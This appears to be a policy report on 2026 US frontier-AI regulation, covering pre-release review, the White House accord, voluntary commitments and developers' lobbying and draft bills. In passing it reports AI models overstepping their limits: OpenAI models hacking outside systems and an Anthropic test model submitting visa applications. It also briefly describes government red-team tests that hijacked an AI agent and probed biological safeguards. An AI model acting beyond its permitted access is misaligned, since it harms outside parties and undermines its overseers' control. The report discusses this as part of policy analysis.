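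Lyons relies on companies to police themselves for commercial and reputational reasons, and OpenAI's recent record is mixed. The company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A day later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

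Learning from lawsuits is also slow. If a case takes three years and a developer replaces its best model every five months, the court will be judging a model about seven generations old. That delay may be acceptable for most failures, which are common and do limited damage. It is too long for engineered pathogens, because there may be no smaller incident first to serve as a warning. A regulator could also learn from practice, without waiting for someone to sue, by collecting test results and reports of near misses from every developer.

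### Control over what models say

A government that can delay a model's release can ask for concessions in return for approval. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute in Florida, Loesel (2026) describes how this could happen. A developer earns nothing from a new model until officials approve it, so it has a strong reason to give them what they want. At first, officials might ask only for safeguards against cyberweapons. A later administration might ask the company to prevent outputs the administration considers harmful, or to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel points to China's filing system, which began as a lighter registration requirement.

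US officials have already shown an interest in what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". That order applied to government purchases, whereas a power to approve models before release would affect everyone's access to them.

American film censorship is a closer precedent than China. From the 1910s, several states let cinemas show only films that a censor had approved. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1915. In 1951 New York withdrew its approval of an Italian film, *The Miracle*, because officials judged it sacrilegious. The Court responded the next year by extending free-speech protection to films. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) it added that censors who wanted to stop a film had to go to court quickly and prove their case. Maryland's board, the last one run by a state, closed in 1981.

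This history supports Loesel's fear, since the censors did use their power against unwelcome ideas, and the courts took 50 years to restrain them properly. It also suggests that a safer law would limit officials to considering a short list of dangers, set them a deadline, and require them to justify any refusal before a judge. US courts have not settled how far free-speech protection extends to a model's output, so Congress would do better to write these limits into the statute than to rely on judges to add them.

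Rejecting an approval law would not remove the government's leverage. It can still cancel contracts, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A company under informal pressure may have no statute that defines what officials can demand. The speech argument is therefore strong against a broad power to approve models, but much weaker against a law that requires tests for pathogen design and gives nobody a veto.

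### Defending the likely targets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that controlling access to models can work for long. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats licences to build or distribute powerful models as a form of nonproliferation, along with export controls and bans on publishing weights. All three try to limit how many people have the technology.

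They make several arguments against this:

- Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling. A licensing system would have to cover more and more developers, in every country, to keep working.
- If only a few companies may offer models, more of the economy will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect all of it.
- A model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, and an email provider that sees thousands of copies going out has a better chance of telling which.

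Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks. This includes finding and fixing software flaws in hospital and other networks before attackers use them and, for laboratories, checking who is ordering synthetic DNA. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four categories of resilience in their plan: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy capacity for defense, taking measures that help however AI develops, and taking measures that assume people will keep control of it. These defenses work against attacks using any model, including foreign models and those whose developers ignored the law.

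*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Downes, an education researcher who reviewed Kapoor's case, lists three objections to extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, limits the freedom of those not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The last objection would not apply to a licensing law that Congress passed in the ordinary way.

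Their position leaves room for some regulation. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. They also want governments to gather better evidence about AI risks. Compulsory tests that produce such evidence without deciding whether a model may be released could fit their approach fairly well.

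Resilience is difficult mainly because so many organizations have to act. A check before release involves perhaps five developers, whereas the United States has about 6,000 hospitals, many with old equipment and little money for security. Downes reports this as the major objection to Kapoor's view, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into more drastic measures.

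A check before release can also give defenders time. Suppose that they need P days to fix the flaws a new model can find, and that they get access H days before attackers do. They are then exposed for

P − H days

or not at all if H is larger than P. If P is 120 and defenders can use the model throughout a 45-day review, they are exposed for 75 days. If they have to wait for the public release like everyone else, H is zero and the review merely postpones the same 120 days of exposure. Project Glasswing gave some defenders a head start without a law. A law could extend such access to more of them, though the head start would end early if a competitor released an equally capable model.

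Resilience also works better against some threats than others, so the argument against checks is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A software company can sometimes send out a fix within days, but vaccines take months to make and distribute.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, the middle of the range they consider possible. Someone could agree with them about the median and still want checks because of a small chance of something much worse. On the other hand, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, rejects their view of AI as just another tool but says their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that if AI is exceptionally powerful, slowing defenders while adversaries speed up is especially dangerous.

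### The cost of waiting

A review delays a model's benefits as well as its dangers. Customers keep using an older model, security teams wait for a better tool, and foreign competitors get time to catch up. Trump, who opposes restrictions on AI development, said in September that the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place".

Anthropic's releases give an idea of the size of the delay. The company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, which was 153 days later. A single review would take up the following share of that interval:

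- 30 days, the most that the June order allows for voluntary access: 30 ÷ 153 ≈ 20%;
- 45 days, the minimum in Senator Warner's September bill: 45 ÷ 153 ≈ 29%.

These figures are upper bounds on the delay from one review that finishes on time. Developers already test a finished model before releasing it, and officials could work during the same weeks. If the review lasts R days and the company's own tests would have taken T days anyway, the added delay is only

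R − T days

or zero if T is larger. METR, for example, had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, or about two weeks. With T at 14, a 30-day review adds 16 days, about 10% of the interval, and a 45-day review adds 31 days, about 20%.

The percentages also do not mean that AI would improve 20% or 29% more slowly, because a developer can train its next model while officials examine the current one. If every review takes the same time, customers get each model a few weeks late, but new models still arrive at the same rate. During the review, the developer can keep using the model for research, and the government can use it too if the law allows. A short review would therefore hurt a company's sales more than the country's technical lead.

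The delay could be much longer if officials missed their deadlines, or asked for changes and then restarted the review. Additional reviews would also lengthen it. If Mythos 5.1 had needed its own 30-day review between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the two reviews would have taken up 60 of the 153 days, or 39%.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new model is worth $20 million a day more to its users than the old one. A 16-day delay then costs them $320 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the review pays for itself when it reduces the probability by more than

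$320 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,100. Supporters of mandatory checks might find that easy to believe of a model with dangerous biological abilities. Lyons would presumably doubt that a government test could achieve it. For a minor update that adds no dangerous abilities, the delay would almost certainly cost more than it was worth, which is a good reason to limit reviews to large increases in capability.

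### The White House accord

The leading voluntary alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it but did not sign.

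The accord is under 400 words long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The companies did not set dates for these layers until December 3, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
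| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The internal controls apply during training as well as after release, so they also cover models that a company uses only internally. The companies can start using these controls without waiting for Congress.

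The accord has large gaps, however. It sets no penalties and gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee should make sure the company fixes it, but the accord does not require the company to hold the model back in the meantime. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". In New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke it. He thought, though, that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

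The accord also does not say who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can perform them, but the criticism is sound. Developers will choose their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

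The government has since added some supervision. In early October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. A State Department spokesman said its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

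The December dates made the promises easier to check, but some of the wording is noncommittal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement saying only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. The companies write the minimum standards themselves, so two of them could meet the same deadline with very different protections.

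### How companies kept earlier promises

Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the accord's steps repeat what the companies already did or had promised to do. The companies' record on those earlier promises is uneven.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments on what each had publicly disclosed about its compliance. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score means that the public had no way to tell whether a company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke it, because the company may have good security that it has not disclosed.

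At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. METR counted 12 of the 20 as having published frameworks by March 2025. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft, which it said it would finish within three months but finished in about six.

Companies and their critics have also disagreed about what the companies' commitments require. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them, and there was no one to settle the dispute.

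Voluntary testing by the government has a better record. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to the Commerce Department's testing center before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to Loesel. Loesel wants to keep this system instead of creating a veto. Compliance is easier to check than with most pledges, because the government knows whether a company has handed over a model. But a company that dislikes the results can still release the model or stop taking part.

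Competition can weaken even sincere promises. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. One careless company could still give a more careful one a reason to lower its standards, and nothing in the September accord prevents this.

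## How developers try to shape the rules

Voluntary testing gives governments access to frontier models on terms that developers can change. A law could make that access compulsory, but officials would still depend on developers for much of what they know about the models. This dependence gives developers some influence over the rules even without lobbying.

Critics worry that developers' influence will lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry, or its largest companies, instead of the public. Influence alone does not prove capture, since a company can also persuade legislators with sound arguments.

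### Why regulators need developers

A developer observes its model through months of training and internal use and knows which tests it ran and which it skipped, while officials see much less. Officials also need unusual access, because testing what an attacker could get out of a model often requires a version without the usual refusals. If the model's weights are secret, only the developer can supply that version. Few people outside the companies evaluate frontier models full-time, so the person best able to explain a model to a legislator often works for the company that built it.

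The safety framework is an example of the influence this brings. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Two years later California made such documents compulsory for large developers, and left each company free to decide how much risk was too much. This may have been sensible, since the companies had shown the idea was workable and legislators had no better model to follow. But it meant the industry had designed the main safety duty that the state imposed on it.

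### Testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic also submits models to the UK AI Security Institute before deployment, and it has lobbied for well-funded testing teams in the US government.

OpenAI described government testing of its systems in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, they could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI's testers tried to get around the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them versions of its models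 without some of the usual protections and let them read the monitoring system's reasoning.

Voluntary testing teaches the government's staff how to test a frontier model and gives the company expert security work at little cost. The company can also tell legislators that testing already works without a law. OpenAI made a similar argument in March 2025, when it proposed to the White House that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws.

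### Private briefings

Developers also brief officials privately. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it said it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with the US government. Briefings like these give officials time to prepare, but outsiders cannot check what the company said or asked for.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before announcing them. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies plan to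 switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Telling the government first was probably the right decision, because it let the National Security Agency warn the operators of the most sensitive US networks on December 2, three days before the companies told the public about the weaknesses. Officials also did not have to rely on the companies' claims, because Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026).

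Still, the companies decided what to test for and when to disclose what they found. California's incident-reporting requirement does not seem to cover a discovery like this, because nothing had gone wrong. A company that brings officials such important news will also find it easier to get a meeting about legislation.

### Public proposals and private amendments

Developers sometimes try to influence the rules publicly. In June 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times against a Senate draft that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, and asked for a national transparency standard instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he thought ten years was far too long for a technology moving this fast and that the ban could leave nobody overseeing it. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published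 safety policies, but that no federal law required them to. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Developers also try to amend bills, which gets less attention but can matter more. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The company wanted them to remove a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to have the state punish developers mainly after harm had occurred. Legislators removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's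 benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes a December 2026 post in which Amodei described his part in shaping an AI bill. He believed Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one big AI company was neutral, and that the big companies disliked it far more than most legislation. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with its sponsors. He also wrote most of the letter proposing amendments and phoned the governor.

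His account of the industry leaves out Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, who publicly backed the bill a month before the veto. But it shows how a single company can change a bill. Anthropic's conditions had more influence than a flat refusal from Google or Meta because Anthropic was the leading developer most likely to support SB 1047. The changes weakened the bill, which was still vetoed.

In a post, Amodei said that Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts after SB 53 became law, and that the company played a key role in the Illinois law. The post drew nearly 1.9 million views, many of them from people who objected to a company executive designing laws. 凤凰网 quotes a critic who accused Amodei of trying to control who may develop AI.

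### Lobbying, elections and hiring

OpenAI and Anthropic have rapidly increased their spending on federal lobbying, according to lobbying disclosures. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million in the same years. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, though much of that was for issues other than AI. These totals exclude lobbying of state legislatures, which have produced most of the binding US rules.

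Far more money goes into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favors a single national policy over separate state laws. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

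Meta set up its own committees, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. One of the group's founders, Brad Carson, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, so one of the best-known advocates of binding rules has a financial link to a company those rules would cover.

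On these figures, the two larger efforts had

($125 million + $65 million) ÷ $20 million = 9.5

times as much money as Anthropic gave. The comparison is rough, because it mixes money raised, planned and donated, and it dates from early in the election year.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the results do not show whether the spending worked, because Leading the Future and Public First both supported candidates from both parties. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports a view that voters had signaled unhappiness about AI and that Democrats were taking this seriously. If so, any AI company may find the winners harder to persuade.

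People also move between the companies and the government. Paul Christiano, who once led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic the following year. Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 and now works at OpenAI. Such moves could lead officials to share the industry's assumptions or go easy on a company they hope to join, though these examples don't show that anyone did a favor for an employer. An institute that refused to hire people from developers would struggle to find staff who had worked on a frontier model.

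### Anthropic's framework and the leaked draft

Outsiders can seldom compare what a company says publicly about regulation with what it gives legislators privately, but in 2026 they could do so with Anthropic. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* to accompany Amodei's essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

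*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page draft bill, last edited on September 29. The findings section was empty, several penalties were blank, and Anthropic's name did not appear. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later confirmed that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices.

The draft kept the framework's evaluations roughly every six months and its compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and would cover more models. The draft and the framework differ more on who would have power over developers.

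| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator licensing | Set standards, explore licensing, and perhaps assign highly rated evaluators at random | Evaluators register and certify themselves, with no licence |
| Who can block a model | Options ranging from direct agency orders to court enforcement | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds for blocking | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
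| Preemption | Only alongside a rigorous federal regime, and then narrowly | State rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and state power to suspend models over catastrophic risk |
| Rule-making | Yearly review of which developers are covered, with a possible wider role for the agency | No power to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

The draft left out a licence for evaluators, which the framework had only proposed exploring. But the framework had also warned that companies would shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and it suggested ratings, random assignment and pooled funding as remedies. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete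 to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

**Blocking.** The framework had already listed court enforcement as an option, although some critics treated it as a retreat. Under that option, the agency would have to sue to get a remedy, but in an emergency it might impose one provisionally, subject to later court review. The framework would also have let the agency act when a developer had not completed an evaluation, or had denied the evaluator enough time or access. This matters because a missing evaluation is much easier to prove in court than an imminent catastrophe.

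The draft also made it harder for the government to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from an evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

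**Preemption.** The framework allowed for federal law to displace state rules on testing, evaluators and reporting, but only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposed. The draft's preemption covered much the same subjects but did not meet that condition. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.

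The draft would displace state laws and would not let the Commerce Department write standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim considers this rigidity indefensible given how fast Anthropic itself expects AI to improve. The framework had called for regulators to keep up with the technology, though it was vague about how much power they would need.

Hashim also credits the draft with improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on company security and on handling models that escape containment or automate AI research. The draft was therefore more than an attempt to avoid regulation. But most of what Anthropic strengthened concerns developers' obligations, and it weakened the government's powers to act when developers fail to meet them.

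### Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Cimino's response. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a federal law that left the states unconstrained.

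Cimino compared the draft's provisions on blocking models to existing laws on workplace safety and dangerous chemicals, under which courts can act quickly in an emergency. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also said the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. Stanciuc, however, reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the draft makes an exception for national security powers.

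Mowshowitz was not persuaded by the comparison. He argued that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, and that even there the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. If a model might do irreversible damage, he wants the government to take it down first and argue afterwards. He accepts that officials could abuse this power, but suspects that Anthropic put its business interests first.

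Amodei gave a further defense in December, after Bullock wrote that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions. According to 凤凰网, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text to look like a complete bill and making the preemption clause too broad. He said he had not read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that he would have read every word of a real bill twice and spent weeks in Washington.

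This explains how the draft could differ from the framework without anyone intending to mislead the public, but it is a weaker excuse for circulating the draft. The offices that received it were working on AI legislation, and a legislator with few technical staff may well use whatever text is available. An example from the company best known for supporting regulation could also become the most that other companies would accept.

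By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems may improve their successors, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside the company.

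### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI has both called for regulation and lobbied to weaken it. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a televised Senate committee hearing that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. The following month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. The company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category subject to the Act's strictest requirements. The two positions can be consistent, since a company might want strict rules for future models and lighter ones for those it already sells.

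OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter, arguing that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that Congress should handle frontier safety. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision, and that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told U.S. senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the country's lead in AI.

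According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI also opposed SB 53 at first. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. While the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin's organization, Encode, which supported the bill. Calvin said the subpoena demanded his private messages about SB 53, and he saw it as intimidation. OpenAI said it was investigating whether Encode had ties to Musk, who was suing the company.

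By 2026 OpenAI was pressing California to toughen the law it had opposed. But in April, Wired reported that the company also backed an Illinois bill to protect developers from liability for some catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill.

On September 9, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourned. These would include:

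- common protocols for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity requirements and clear rules for reporting incidents;
- compulsory monitoring for misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developer intended;
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls;
- alignment evaluations that a model must go through before deployment.

OpenAI also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots. Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states create a common standard that Congress can later adopt. In early 2025, OpenAI had asked the federal government to protect it from state laws.

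OpenAI now seems to want real obligations, several of which go beyond California's law. But its list leaves open who would judge the evaluation before deployment. If the developer does, the requirement is close to what leading companies already do, but if a government official does, it resembles the approval that Altman called disastrous. The timing is also a reason to be cautious about the company's motives. OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems that summer and rules were starting to look likely, which gave the company a reason to help write them. According to Stanciuc, a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

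### Google, Meta and the investors

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Google has since asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. It signed the European code of practice but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond what the AI Act required. Meta has a particular interest in how rules treat published weights, because it released the weights of many of its models and could not withdraw them if a regulator told it to. Both companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026.

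Investors fought SB 1047 harder than most developers did. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator warned that it would harm small companies and open models. They also suggested that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how someone might misuse a model. Wiener wrote to both firms in July 2024 that the prison claim was untrue because the bill's criminal penalty was for knowingly lying to the government. Legislators removed that penalty in August.

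An investor that owns shares in many start-ups has a financial interest in keeping their costs low, but it may still be right that a rule would hurt them. Congress also hears less often from small companies than from OpenAI or Google. The false claim about prison is a better reason to distrust the campaign than the investors' financial interest.

### What policy experts report

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied these channels by interviewing 17 experts on AI policy. They asked what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. They then counted how many interviews mentioned each method:

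| Method | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
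| Media capture: influencing news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting more often than lobbying, which suggests that records of lobbying expenses miss much of the influence.

The numbers show how many experts mentioned each method, but they are weak evidence of how well it works. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and experts who already worry about capture may have been more willing to talk about it. The study recorded perceptions and did not trace any company's request into a final law. It came out before the leaked draft and the large election committees of 2025 and 2026, so election money might rank higher if someone repeated the interviews now.

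Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, better access to policymakers for civil society groups, and stricter transparency and ethics rules. More government expertise would address the cause most directly, because officials who can check a company's claims have less need to trust it.

### Judging a company's advocacy

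A company's support for a rule is stronger evidence of public spirit when the rule would cost it something. Let S be the company's support for a particular rule. Then

odds after = odds before × P(S if public-spirited) ÷ P(S if self-serving)

Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be public-spirited as not. For a cheap disclosure rule that the company already follows, the chance that it would endorse the rule might be 90% if it is public-spirited and 80% if it isn't. The ratio is 1.125, so an endorsement raises the observer's belief that the company is public-spirited only from 50% to about 53%. For an expensive rule, the chances might be 50% and 10%, a ratio of 5, and an endorsement would raise the belief to about 83%. These numbers are illustrative, but endorsements of SB 53 from companies that already published safety frameworks are weak evidence of their motives for the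 same reason as in the first case.

An estimate of what a rule costs a developer has to include the rule's effect on competitors. A company may gain from a rule that costs it $10 million if the same rule costs its rival $50 million.

Comparing a company's public positions with its private ones also helps. A company gains goodwill from a public proposal whether or not it becomes law, whereas a confidential draft is closer to what the company would accept. By this measure, the leaked bill counts against Anthropic. But a private draft may also be weaker because it was written to win votes, as Cimino said, so a fair comparison depends on which concessions legislators had demanded. Republicans had asked for preemption, but it is harder to see who outside the industry had asked for evaluators without licences.

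Voluntary compliance is another useful sign of a developer's good faith, provided that it continues once it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic accepted METR's evaluators before any law required it to, but then withheld most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which weakens the case that it acted in good faith.

These tests may never produce a clear answer, because people in a company can sincerely want a rule that also helps their business. Anthropic, for example, prefers court enforcement. The Commerce Department had made it withdraw two models in June, so it had a strong commercial reason to want the government to go through a judge. But a judge would equally protect OpenAI, or a small developer that had annoyed the White House, and the public has an interest in preventing officials from using safety powers to punish companies they dislike.

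Legislators can act without deciding which motive was stronger. They could keep judicial review, which protects every developer, and change the instruction that requires judges to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available.

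## What a security assessment would test and how far its results can be trusted

A judge or official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would have to rely largely on test results. Developers and government institutes published many in 2026, and a series of accidents that summer exposed some weaknesses in their tests.

A full assessment has roughly seven steps:

1. Choose the threats, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
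2. Test what the model can do with its safeguards removed.
3. Put the safeguards back and try to get around them.
4. Examine how well the developer protects the model's weights.
5. Judge how much risk remains.
6. Decide whether to release the model, and on what conditions.
7. Monitor the model after release, and test it again when something changes.

Testers first remove the model's safeguards to find out what someone could do with it after stealing it or getting past its defenses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's new flagship model on September 3, covers most of the seven steps.

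### Cyber tests

Cyber tests measure whether a model can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. The two skills can develop separately. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but remained well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

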